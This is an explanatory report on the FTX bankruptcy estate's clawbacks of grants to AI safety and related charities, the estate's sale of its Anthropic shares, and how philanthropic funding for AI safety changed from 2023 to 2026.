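Once FTX was bankrupt, grantees still waiting for money the Future Fund had promised had little hope of collecting it, because a promise to make a gift is often hard to enforce even against a donor with plenty of money. Grantees that had already been paid could face demands to return the money. American law lets the managers of a bankrupt company demand the return of gifts, even from charities that did nothing wrong, and FTX's managers used this power against several groups that work on AI or support people who do.

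### How an estate takes back a gift

When a company files for bankruptcy, its property goes into an estate, which managers run for the benefit of the people the company owes. A company that can't pay its debts is in effect giving away its creditors' money when it makes a donation, so the law lets the estate undo some transfers from before the filing. This is a clawback. The estate has to show that the money belonged to the bankrupt company and that the transfer meets the conditions of at least one of these rules:

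| Rule | How far back it applies | What the estate has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 90 days before the filing, or a year for insiders such as directors | The company was insolvent and paid an existing debt, so one creditor got more than its fair share |
| Actual fraud | Two years under federal law, usually four under Delaware law | The company made the transfer to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors |
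| Constructive fraud | Two years under federal law, usually four under Delaware law | The company was insolvent, or close to it, and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return |

The 90-day rule is the best known, but it doesn't normally apply to donations because a gift doesn't pay off a debt, though an instalment due under a binding grant agreement might count as a debt. The fraud rules were a greater risk to most grantees. They cover everything the Future Fund ever paid out, because the fund opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy.

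"Fraud" here refers to the donor's conduct. To establish actual fraud, the estate has to prove what the people running the company intended, and the recipient's intentions don't matter. Constructive fraud doesn't require bad intentions from anyone. If an insolvent company gives a laboratory $1 million, the company gets nothing in return and its creditors have $1 million less to share. The laboratory's research may be worth far more than that to the world, but only what the company itself received counts under the law.

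Good faith doesn't protect a charity the way it protects a supplier. A shop that sold FTX $1 million of computers in good faith and at a fair price can keep the payment because it gave value in return. A charity that accepted $1 million in good faith gave FTX no such value, so it may have to repay the money even if it has already spent all of it on the agreed work.

Congress created an exemption for donations in 1998, after bankruptcy trustees had sued churches over their members' gifts. It protects gifts of up to 15 percent of the donor's yearly income, and larger ones that fit the donor's usual giving. But it covers only individual donors and does not protect against claims of actual fraud.

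Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the groups that FTX later sued, argued in an online discussion that extending the exemption to companies and foundations would be a substantial improvement. Another participant replied that it wouldn't help in a case like FTX's, where the donor was committing fraud, and that broad protection would encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money to charity just before it fails. He added that a charity at least gets some use out of a donation it later has to repay, while the defrauded customers got nothing. This reply seems strong where the fraud is as large as FTX's, but it is weaker for a company that made ordinary donations and later failed through bad luck.

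If a charity passes the money on, the estate can pursue the next recipient too, but a recipient who gave value for the money in good faith, without knowing that the original payment could be reversed, can keep it. The estate generally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, which for FTX meant until November 2024. After that, a grantee was largely safe from a lawsuit unless the estate had already sued it or it had agreed to extend the deadline.

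### The claim against Goodly Labs

FTX's claim against the Goodly Institute, a non-profit usually called Goodly Labs, shows how these rules apply to a grant. Goodly received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and another $185,000 on 17 October. The larger payment is probably the Future Fund's grant for Public Editor, Goodly's project on misinformation in the news. The legal arguments would be much the same for a grant to an alignment laboratory.

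FTX filed for bankruptcy 248 days after Goodly got the $500,000 and 25 days after it got the $185,000. Only the October payment falls within 90 days of the filing, but both fall within two years. FTX sued on 8 November 2024, three days before the second anniversary of its bankruptcy. It relied on both fraud rules for both payments and did not use the preference rule. The FTX Recovery Trust, which took over the estate's claims when FTX's repayment plan came into force, has continued the case.

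Goodly asked the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware to dismiss the suit. Chief Judge Karen Owens mostly refused in the *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, dated 27 February 2026. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether they would be enough to win.

Goodly's main argument was that the money came from FTX's charitable foundation, which never filed for bankruptcy. Courts have held that an estate can't recover property that never belonged to a bankrupt company. But the complaint alleges that most of the foundation's money came from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which had mixed its own funds with FTX customers' deposits. It also alleges that the same few people controlled the companies and the foundation, and that each payment went from the companies through the foundation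 to Goodly in a single day. Owens held that if these allegations are true, the payments were transfers of the bankrupt companies' property.

Goodly also argued that nothing connected its grant to the fraud. Owens disagreed, reasoning that donations made Bankman-Fried and his colleagues look good, which helped hide the fraud and encouraged outsiders to invest money that FTX needed to fill the hole in its accounts. She accepted that a company can have legitimate business reasons to give to charity, but saw no sign of them in the complaint. Her reasoning would apply to nearly every FTX gift, since almost any gift to a respectable cause improves the donor's reputation. It is also fairly generous to the estate, because in an earlier FTX case the court dismissed a similar claim about the purchase of a company after the estate failed to explain how the purchase helped the fraud.

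The court dismissed only the estate's unjust enrichment claim. Under Delaware law, such a claim usually requires some wrongdoing or mistake, or a recipient closely aligned with the wrongdoer, and the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. The fraudulent transfer claims survived despite this, but the estate still has to prove its allegations before Goodly can be required to repay the $685,000.

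### Who repaid

Effective Ventures made by far the largest known repayment of any group close to the field. It was a pair of charities, one American and one British, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, the Long-Term Future Fund and other projects. In December 2023, it announced that the charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

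Other accounts of the settlement give smaller sums because they cover only one of the charities. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) covers the American charity's agreement. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), by the Charity Commission for England and Wales, puts the British charity's payment at $4,246,503. Subtracting this from the total leaves $22,540,000 for the American charity, which matches Cameron's $22.5 million.

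FTX's companies had also donated about $2.7 million to the American charity in 2018 and 2019, and the estate gave up its claim to that money as part of the deal. That claim would have been harder to win, because most of the payments were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it's less clear that the companies were insolvent when they made them.

A law firm hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there knew about the criminal fraud, but the charities still returned 100 percent. They didn't need to use ordinary donations, because all the money either had come from FTX or had a donor who knew about the settlement and supported it. According to the Charity Commission, the British charity had set aside £3.3 million and $300,000 within days of the bankruptcy. At the exchange rate of the time, that was roughly the $4.2 million it later returned.

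Little of the $26.8 million returned in the settlement had been specifically for AI safety. Most of the American charity's share had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, and about $750,000 had been for the Long-Term Future Fund.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, also returned its grant, $1.25 million that it had received from the FTX Foundation in 2022. After the collapse, ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the money aside. In a 2024 update, ARC added that it had returned the grant to the estate, less legal and administrative expenses, so the payment was somewhat less than $1.25 million. Some accounts omit the return and report only the earlier intention.

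ARC called its decision particularly straightforward because it hadn't spent most of the money and other donors were willing to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants, especially on work they would not otherwise have done. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, said on the EA Forum that it had also returned all its FTX money after settlement talks, but it did not give the amount there.

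Other charities negotiated to repay only part of their grants. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another non-profit, the New Venture Fund, and had already passed it on to the charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less their costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. In return, the charities that had received the money no longer faced the risk of a clawback. In such cases, the original work still happens, but other donors pay for it.

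The estate had good reasons to negotiate with intermediaries rather than pursue everyone the intermediaries had funded. At $1,000 an hour, which is not unusual for lawyers in a large bankruptcy, a 50-hour dispute over a $50,000 grant would cost as much as the grant. FTX's lawyers told the court it would have been uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients of money that had passed through Effective Ventures.

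### Two cases with no clear ending

On 25 October 2023, FTX asked the court for permission to subpoena the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and field-building. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center in 2022 and wanted information about the payments and any contracts. The request doesn't show that the Center repaid anything or that the estate sued it. The $6.5 million may include the unlisted AI grant of about $5 million that the Future Fund's staff had chosen by June, though nothing confirms this.

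FTX sued Lightcone Infrastructure on 13 May 2024, along with the Center for Applied Rationality, which Lightcone was legally part of, and the company that owned Lightcone's conference venue, a former hotel in Berkeley called the Rose Garden Inn. Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and in 2022 it also ran offices for people in the field.

Accounts of the sum at stake conflict. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* describes a claim for $4.9 million, made up of a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 transfers totalling $2.9 million by October. It also mentions an additional $1 million deposit for the hotel, which would bring the total to $5.9 million. Habryka puts the grants at around $4 million, excluding the $1 million deposit. If he is right, the $4.9 million probably already includes the deposit.

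He also says that Lightcone never owned the deposit, which was FTX's money held by the company handling the sale. The purchase closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. By the time the deposit was due back, nobody he knew was left at FTX to arrange its return.

Lightcone had spent almost all of the grants by the time FTX collapsed, and it ran out of money in early 2023. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, and it declined. He also asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but its grant barely covered Lightcone's existing liabilities. He says he then offered the estate about $700,000, or 17.5 percent of $4 million, and that the estate rejected this without a counter-offer and sued. FTX complained that the defendants had ignored its messages for months. Habryka admits he ignored some of them on his lawyers' advice and now thinks this was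 a mistake.

PacerMonitor's copy of the court's list of filings, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), shows no settlement. But the copy was current only to July 2024, just after the two sides had agreed to give the defendants more time to respond, so the case may well have ended since. If Lightcone repaid any money, the amount is not established.

Lightcone and Effective Ventures were in similar legal positions, since both had accepted donations in 2022 and neither is accused of knowing about the fraud. The main difference seems to have been that Effective Ventures still had FTX's funds, or donors willing to replace them, and Lightcone had neither.

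### How much of the AI money the records account for

| Recipient | Received from FTX in 2022 | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.79 million, mostly not for AI safety | The full amount |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Unknown |
| Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality | About $4 million, plus the disputed deposit | Unknown |
| ARC | $1.25 million | $1.25 million, less expenses |
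| Goodly Labs | $685,000 | Nothing by February 2026, as far as the court order shows |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Unknown | The full amount |

The Future Fund probably granted $24 million to $30 million for AI safety. Only two FTX payments in the records clearly belong in that total, those to the Center for AI Safety and ARC. Together they come to $7.75 million, or 26 to 32 percent of the total. Adding Lightcone and Goodly would raise the share, but the fund may have counted both under other headings, such as community building, and not as AI safety.

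ARC's grant is the only direct AI safety grant with a known repayment, and it is 4 or 5 percent of the total. AI safety's true share is higher, because it should also include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's money and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's $750,000.

It is even harder to say how much grant money the fund never paid, because its staff published no list of unpaid grants. According to Protos, FTX approved a $1.5 million grant for Lightcone in October 2022, weeks before the collapse, but it is unclear whether Lightcone received the money.

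A grant outside AI safety shows what a complete record would look like. The family foundation of FTX's founders promised ProPublica, an American news organisation, $5 million over three years for its reporting. ProPublica received $1.6 million but never got the other $3.4 million, and it later agreed to return what it had received.

There is no comparable record for $16 million to $22 million of the Future Fund's AI grants. Much of this money went, or was supposed to go, to individuals and small projects, which the estate had little reason to spend money pursuing. The estate could also settle small claims without filing each agreement publicly. The lack of a lawsuit therefore doesn't show whether a grantee received any money or, if so, returned it.

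### The Anthropic shares

FTX's estate recovered far more from its investment in Anthropic than from any charity. FTX had paid $500 million for the shares. In early 2024 the estate asked the court to approve a procedure for selling them at "the most optimal and appropriate time", the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. FTX's lawyers argued that growing interest in AI had made the shares much more valuable. Amazon and Google had both agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic the previous autumn.

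The estate soon sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). FTX had paid about $333 million for those shares, so the estate got back more than two and a half times the purchase price. It sold the rest in mid-2024 for about $452 million, bringing the total to roughly $1.34 billion. The Effective Ventures settlement equals 3 percent of the proceeds from the first sale.

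If the estate had kept its Anthropic shares until September 2025, they would have been worth several times what it received for them. Its sales valued the company at roughly $18 billion, and a funding round that month valued it at $183 billion. The stake would have grown by a smaller factor than the company's valuation, because Anthropic had issued many new shares in the meantime and FTX's would have become a smaller part of the company.

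That doesn't make the sale a mistake. The estate's job was to repay customers who had already waited more than a year for their money, and few of them had chosen to invest their savings in an AI company. If Anthropic had done badly, they would have borne the loss.

### Repaying the customers did not end the claims

By May 2024, the estate expected to repay most customers about 118 percent of what FTX owed them, and some as much as 142 percent, according to Fortune (2024). McGrath (2025) reports that payments began in February 2025 with about $1.2 billion, out of a total of up to $16.5 billion.

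Many customers felt worse off than these percentages suggest. The estate valued their accounts at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, so a customer who had held bitcoin got back its dollar value on that date, with interest, and missed most of the large rise that followed. This also matters for the moral argument. ARC had said it might keep its grant if customers were unexpectedly made whole, but it returned the money anyway.

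The estate kept collecting money despite the expected repayments. It sued Lightcone in the same month that it announced the 118 percent figure, and it kept settling with charities. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) reports two settlements that October worth about $21 million together. Evolve Bank's part was $12.77 million, so the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's was about $8 million.

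In January 2026, the estate scheduled another payment to creditors for 31 March and was still seeking $1 billion from Genesis Digital Assets, according to CoinDesk's *FTX estate sets next creditor payout date as Genesis Digital Assets fights* (2026). Six weeks later, Owens allowed the claim for Goodly's $685,000 to go ahead. That sum is about 0.004 percent of the $16.5 billion that creditors may eventually receive.

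## What grantees and fund managers reported after the collapse

After FTX collapsed, some grants promised to AI safety projects never arrived, and some grantees gave back money they already had. People who ran projects and small funds described the result as a shortage of funding. A field is funding-constrained when good projects go undone for lack of money, rather than for lack of capable people to run them or grantmakers to assess them. The first-hand accounts are fairly good evidence that money for small grants was short in 2023, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. FTX was not the only cause, since other donors had also become poorer in 2022.

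### What grantees lost

The harm to each grantee depended on how much of its grant it had already spent and whether others would support it. The Alignment Research Center could afford to return its $1.25 million because it had spent little of it and other donors were willing to replace the money. Lightcone Infrastructure had already spent almost all of its roughly $4 million, and it ran out of money in early 2023. The news organisation ProPublica ended up with nothing from the $5 million pledged to it.

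These are all established organisations that could look for other donors. Most of the Future Fund's regrants were small, and a researcher who lost a promised grant and took another job had little reason to write about it, so the public cases could understate the harm to individuals. They could also overstate the harm to the field, because grantees that quickly found another donor had little reason to write either.

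### Open Philanthropy's response

On 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's team resigned, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community building. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote that Open Philanthropy's money had no exposure to FTX. He said it would still have to raise its bar for funding, because FTX's grantees would now compete for the same money, its own assets had fallen, and the field was growing. During the pause, it would honour existing commitments, make some urgent grants and prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees. Karnofsky expected many other applicants to wait about a month.

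Six days later, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people affected by the Future Fund's collapse. They could apply if promised money had not arrived, or if they had received money and wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or customers. Staff confirmed that the call also covered organisations that were unwilling to pay salaries with money the bankrupt estate might reclaim.

Open Philanthropy judged applications to the call by the same standard as any others, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It did not plan to insure grantees against clawbacks. One reader pointed out that insurance might attract lawsuits, since an estate has more reason to sue a small charity once someone richer has agreed to pay. Open Philanthropy also let donors of six figures or more contribute to the effort or ask to see particular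 kinds of applications.

Readers disagreed about how much the fund should save. One wanted Open Philanthropy to spend significantly more for about a year. Another replied that a grant from FTX did not prove a project was worth funding, and suggested three-month grants to help people in weaker projects move on. A third argued that the people, the ideas and the Future Fund's vetting had not changed, so an extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. He suggested asking the fund's former staff which grants they had been most excited about.

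Open Philanthropy helped some of these grantees, but it is unclear how much of the gap it filled. Alexander Berger, who became its sole chief executive in 2023, mentioned the programme in two annual reviews without giving a total. He listed it among the year's grantmaking highlights in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023), and wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that the call had led staff to strong opportunities.

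### A higher bar without a smaller budget

The pause ended around the turn of the year. In January 2023 Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy had set its new bar. Staff ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. For any two grants, they ranked higher the one they would choose if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first $1 million may do much more good than the next.

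They then divided the list into tiers and considered what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. They decided to fund grants in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40 percent of the money given in the previous 18 months had gone to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70 percent to grants in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent of that money would have passed the new bar.

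He expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise despite the higher bar. If Open Philanthropy had granted $100 million under the old bar, about $55 million of those grants would still pass, leaving $45 million for projects it had not funded before, including some of FTX's former grantees. To the people who lost their grants, funding would seem to be shrinking, even though total spending had not changed.

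One grant that would no longer have met Open Philanthropy's bar helped Effective Ventures buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford. Berger wrote that the request had come when FTX's huge commitments made money seem plentiful. Open Philanthropy later asked Effective Ventures to sell the building and use the proceeds for its running costs and other projects. Berger regretted the damage to effective altruism's reputation, but he did not think a grant was a mistake just because it fell below a later bar. A funder that expects twice as much money should make some grants that will look worse if the money disappears.

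The new bar also depended on how long Open Philanthropy wanted its money to last, and Karnofsky used horizons of 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5 percent a year after inflation, spending 8 percent of the starting capital each year uses it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5 percent uses it up in about 50. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace, which implies that current spending was about 4 percent a year. At that rate the capital would keep growing, because spending would be less than the assumed return.

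Open Philanthropy therefore could have spent more in 2023, but it was saving the money for later. Karnofsky expected good opportunities to grow faster than the available capital for a few years, and he wanted to have money left to fund them. One reader asked whether 20 to 50 years was too conservative when many people now expected very capable AI much sooner. If those people are right, money saved for the 2040s could arrive too late to pay for any preparation.

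### Donors were losing money before FTX failed

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022. Much of the loss came from shares in Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded as Facebook. By March 2024 the assets had recovered to about 25 percent below their level at the end of 2021.

This affected Open Philanthropy's plans before FTX failed, though apparently not its plans for AI safety. It had aimed to roughly double its grants, from about $400 million in 2021 to about $800 million in 2022, but it changed its plans midway through the year and recommended a little over $650 million. It allocated $350 million to GiveWell's recommended charities instead of the $500 million it had tentatively planned, which accounts for the whole difference. Its longtermist grants grew.

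Berger's 2024 review helps explain why the cut fell on global health. He thought many grants in that area were about equally cost-effective and close to the funding bar, so a small rise in the bar excluded a lot of them. Grants to prevent global catastrophes varied much more, and some were so far above the bar that a small rise didn't affect them.

The fall in Meta's shares probably mattered more to AI safety after November, because it left Open Philanthropy with less money to replace FTX's funding. Karnofsky said that press reports of the couple's net worth understated what was available, partly because they left out money already in foundations. He also said that Meta was a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some people assumed.

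FTX had a larger effect on expectations. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars, which Berger admits was very wrong. Without the fund, expected future funding for preventing catastrophes fell by more than half. Berger assumed by default that the benefits of grants grow with the logarithm of total spending. On that assumption, the good done by one more dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, so halving the total doubles the value of the next dollar.

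Nearly all of that expected money had never been granted. The Future Fund had granted perhaps $24 million to $30 million for AI safety, and not all of it reached the grantees. But people had made plans, and Open Philanthropy had lowered its own bar for grants, expecting much more. Some of the projects that were short of money after the collapse had seemed affordable only because of that expectation.

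### The 2023 appeals

On 29 August 2023, Caleb Parikh and Linch Zhang of EA Funds appealed for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which mainly supports the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had provided 40 percent of the LTFF's funding and 84 percent of the Infrastructure Fund's in 2022, but was now replacing its fixed grants with a temporary match of two dollars for every dollar donated, up to $3.5 million for each fund. The shortage resulted partly from a deliberate effort by EA Funds and Open Philanthropy to become more independent of each other.

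People often quote the funds' gaps as $450,000 and $550,000 a month. These figures come from an update on 13 September, after the appeal had already raised some money:

| Over six months, unless monthly | LTFF | EA Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Target for grants | $6.0 million | $4.8 million |
| Running costs | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Donations expected without an appeal, with the match | $2.1 million | $1.2 million |
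| Shortfall on 29 August | $4.1 million | $3.8 million |
| Raised by 13 September, with the match | $3.3 million | $1.5 million |
| Monthly target for grants | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Monthly grants the new money allowed | $550,000 | $250,000 |
| Remaining monthly gap | $450,000 | $550,000 |

The September figures include only money in the bank and very credible promises, not other donations that were likely to arrive. Zhang thought the two funds were no longer very short of money for the next six months, though both could use more.

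The gaps also depend on the funds' targets. The LTFF based its target of $1 million a month on a funding bar set after November 2022. The fund's departing chair, Asya Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that bar from the funding gaps and available money across the field. The Infrastructure Fund's $800,000 target was the share of its past spending that its managers believed would pass Open Philanthropy's bar for community-building grants. They had only brief input from Open Philanthropy and had not checked whether it agreed with their estimate.

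The LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022, or $1 million a month, but took in only $7.4 million, so it must have been drawing on reserves. With the same income in 2023, it would have been about $380,000 a month short of its $1 million target, not much less than the widely cited $450,000 shortfall. Even if its income had held up, the fund would have had to find more donors or make fewer grants.

Its income fell. Parikh and Zhang thought much of the decline came from FTX's collapse, partly because other longtermist groups now had funding gaps and were competing for the same donors. They also blamed the low prices of technology shares and cryptocurrency. They presented this as a guess and did not estimate how much each cause mattered.

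Some donors had money but did not want to give it. One LessWrong user wrote that they would have sent the LTFF $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not feared that AI safety money helps companies build more powerful systems. They also objected to links between the people in the appeal and organisations such as Anthropic. Nobody can check whether they would have given the money, but a $400,000 donation and its match could have added $1.2 million in total, more than a quarter of the LTFF's original shortfall.

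#### Were the projects any good?

The best evidence that good work is going undone comes from the people reading the applications, because a gap between income and a target does not show this by itself. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager of the LTFF who worked on AI evaluations, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the applications he had read, far more than the fund could afford. Habryka, also a manager, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen at the fund. Many were for people who had just finished the training programme now called MATS and wanted to continue their research. Habryka was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million, so his view supports a smaller shortage than the target implies.

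Both men had incentives to praise the applications, but they also had day jobs and specific knowledge of the work. *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (Parikh, 2023) is harder to learn much from because it uses invented grants to represent the most promising applications the fund was refusing. This protects the applicants' privacy, but readers cannot judge the real projects or find out what happened to them. To test the fund's judgement, someone would have to compare the later work of applicants it only just accepted with that of applicants it only just refused.

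Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful to the LTFF as $140 in three months, or about $350 in six months, after the match ended. One reader doubted the three-month figure, arguing that if waiting made that much difference, the fund could pay researchers half of their grants immediately and the rest when large donors gave later in the year. The reader would rather support 14 researchers this way than 10 with all the money up front.

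Zhang replied that researchers with three months' pay would spend much of that time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Project leaders would also struggle to hire anyone, and the fund could not plan around money that donors were only thinking of giving. These are real problems, and Parikh admitted that his numbers were weak. The match turned $100 into $300, so most of the difference between $100 now and $350 in six months came from the match ending.

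EA Funds (2023) reported that donors had filled Open Philanthropy's match for the LTFF by 21 December, which would have required at least $1.75 million in donations. With the $3.5 million match, that is $5.25 million, or 85 percent of the $6.2 million the fund had wanted for six months. The LTFF was short of money in August, but donors had covered most of the shortage by the end of the year.

### Money or people?

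Open Philanthropy was looking for staff while small funds were asking for money. In September 2023 its only grantmaker working mainly on technical safety described all its AI teams as quite understaffed. Berger later agreed that it had hired too slowly. Its grants to reduce global catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022, while the number of programme staff working on them had only doubled, so each was handling about three and a half times as much money.

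These complaints are compatible, because a large grant can take much less staff time per dollar than a small one. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,000 hours a year to investigate grants. If a $50,000 grant takes 20 hours, she can make 50 of them and give away $2.5 million. If a $5 million grant takes 50 hours, she can make 20 and give away $100 million. A funder with plenty of money and few staff will tend to choose the large grants, while a small fund with part-time managers may have the hours to assess a $50,000 request but not the money to fund it.

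Open Philanthropy could have given more to the LTFF and let its managers assess applications, but it cautioned in EA Funds' announcement of the match that its matching funds were not necessarily a strong endorsement. The money would otherwise probably have gone to other longtermist grants, and Open Philanthropy wanted to reserve its support for the projects it thought best. The two funders therefore disagreed partly about quality. An application could meet the LTFF's bar but not Open Philanthropy's, in which case only the LTFF's managers would attribute its rejection to a lack of money.

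The dispute changed in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several areas of work. Open Philanthropy estimated that these areas made up less than 5 percent of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking. If annual giving was around $750 million, as Open Philanthropy's was in 2023, 5 percent is about $37 million. This is an upper limit for all the areas combined, but even half of it would matter a great deal to smaller donors.

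In December 2024, a recommender in that year's SFF round argued that these decisions had left good AI safety projects without enough money. Good Ventures supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic funding, and groups it would not support could reach only about a quarter of the total. The recommender estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. SFF had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in the round and gave more than $19 million, but funding gaps remained.

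Some of these gaps had little to do with the largest donor's wealth. American foundations cannot fund political campaigns, and some think tanks elsewhere did not want to seem influenced by an American funder. Open Philanthropy was also likely to miss individuals, new groups asking for less than $250,000 and anyone who needed an answer quickly. A quarter of the money is too little only if the groups that can draw on nothing else do more than a quarter of the work worth funding. The recommender had read many applications and was well placed to judge that, but the estimates were rough, and other recommenders might have ranked the projects differently.

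Later events support the argument that there was more good work to fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), staff had at first found too few capable people and too little clarity about what to do. By early 2025, progress was limited mostly by funding and talent, rather than by a lack of useful lines of technical research. Staff published a detailed call for proposals, simplified the approval process and more than tripled technical safety funding in a year, making more than 200 grants.

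The large number of grants in one year suggests that applicants had been waiting for money, or could at least use it quickly. It doesn't show that donors had lacked money, since applicants can also run out when a funder is short of staff. Berger acknowledged that the technical team had started slowly, and its grants grew once it had a better process. The bar for funding may also have fallen, letting in weaker projects, though the letter does not mention this.

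In September 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that staff time was the main limit on its own growth, and that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. Higher salaries could solve part of this shortage of people, since some candidates can earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and Coefficient Giving was encouraging grantees to pay more.

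To save time, a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. They had also made most of their largest grants that year, including $160 million for a new organisation, Resolution. Bigger grants make sense for a funder that is short of staff, but they do little for someone who needs $50,000 for a six-month research project. Such applicants still depend mainly on smaller funds, which have to raise their own money.

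## What funders' own accounts show of spending from 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF together listed about $80 million a year in AI safety grants in 2023 and 2024, slightly less than in 2022. Funding then grew quickly. By its own broader count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year. Most figures for these years come from the funders themselves, and they depend heavily on what each funder includes.

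### Coefficient Giving's competing totals

There are three figures for what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2024, and the largest is more than three and a half times the smallest.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by the technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| AI safety grants in the public database, as counted in January 2025 | $64 million | – | – |
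| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (expected) |
| Two funds listed on the website | – | $409 million | $287 million by mid-October |

The lowest figures come from the March 2026 letter by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, which covers only the technical team's grants. That team funds research on how to make AI systems safe. The letter excludes grants by other teams, which handle policy work and most training programmes.

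The $64 million comes from the overview of grant databases that also supplied many of the figures for 2022. That figure probably misses grants that Open Philanthropy published after January 2025 or filed under other labels. By the same count, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023. The technical team's figure for 2024 is also $46 million, but it measures something different, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that nothing changed between those years.

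Coefficient Giving reported the totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 in its September 2026 post. They cover technical safety, security and field-building, which includes training people and supporting the places where they meet and work. If they include all the technical team's grants, technical research grew from 27 percent of the money in 2024 to 45 percent in 2025, while everything else grew from $122 million to $194 million.

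The $409 million is Manifund's sum of two public lists of 2025 grants. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list has 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund's list has 43 worth $85 million. GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war, so some of the $85 million probably has little to do with AI. But the lists omit grants that Coefficient Giving has not published, so $409 million could be too high or too low. The lists also keep changing. In two weeks of September 2026, the GCR fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or relabelled some grants.

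Coefficient Giving's figures of $168 million, $351 million and over $1 billion are the best series for comparing years, because it counted the same kinds of spending each time and could include unpublished grants. However, the series starts only in 2024, and outsiders can't check it grant by grant. Coefficient Giving also doesn't list policy among the things it counted, so its total spending on AI may be higher.

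### More than $1 billion in 2026

In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. It wanted to help start organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028, and new organisations initially take far more staff time per dollar than existing grantees.

Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to give almost three times as much as in 2025. It committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. If it ends 2026 at exactly $1 billion, the other eleven months will average $59 million each, still twice the monthly average for 2025. Coefficient Giving explained that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, and that it expected other donors to bring a lot of money. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use such money well, so it thought a grant now was worth more than the same grant in two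 years.

A few grants account for much of the rise. The largest is the $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. The three grants total about $298 million, or 30 percent of $1 billion.

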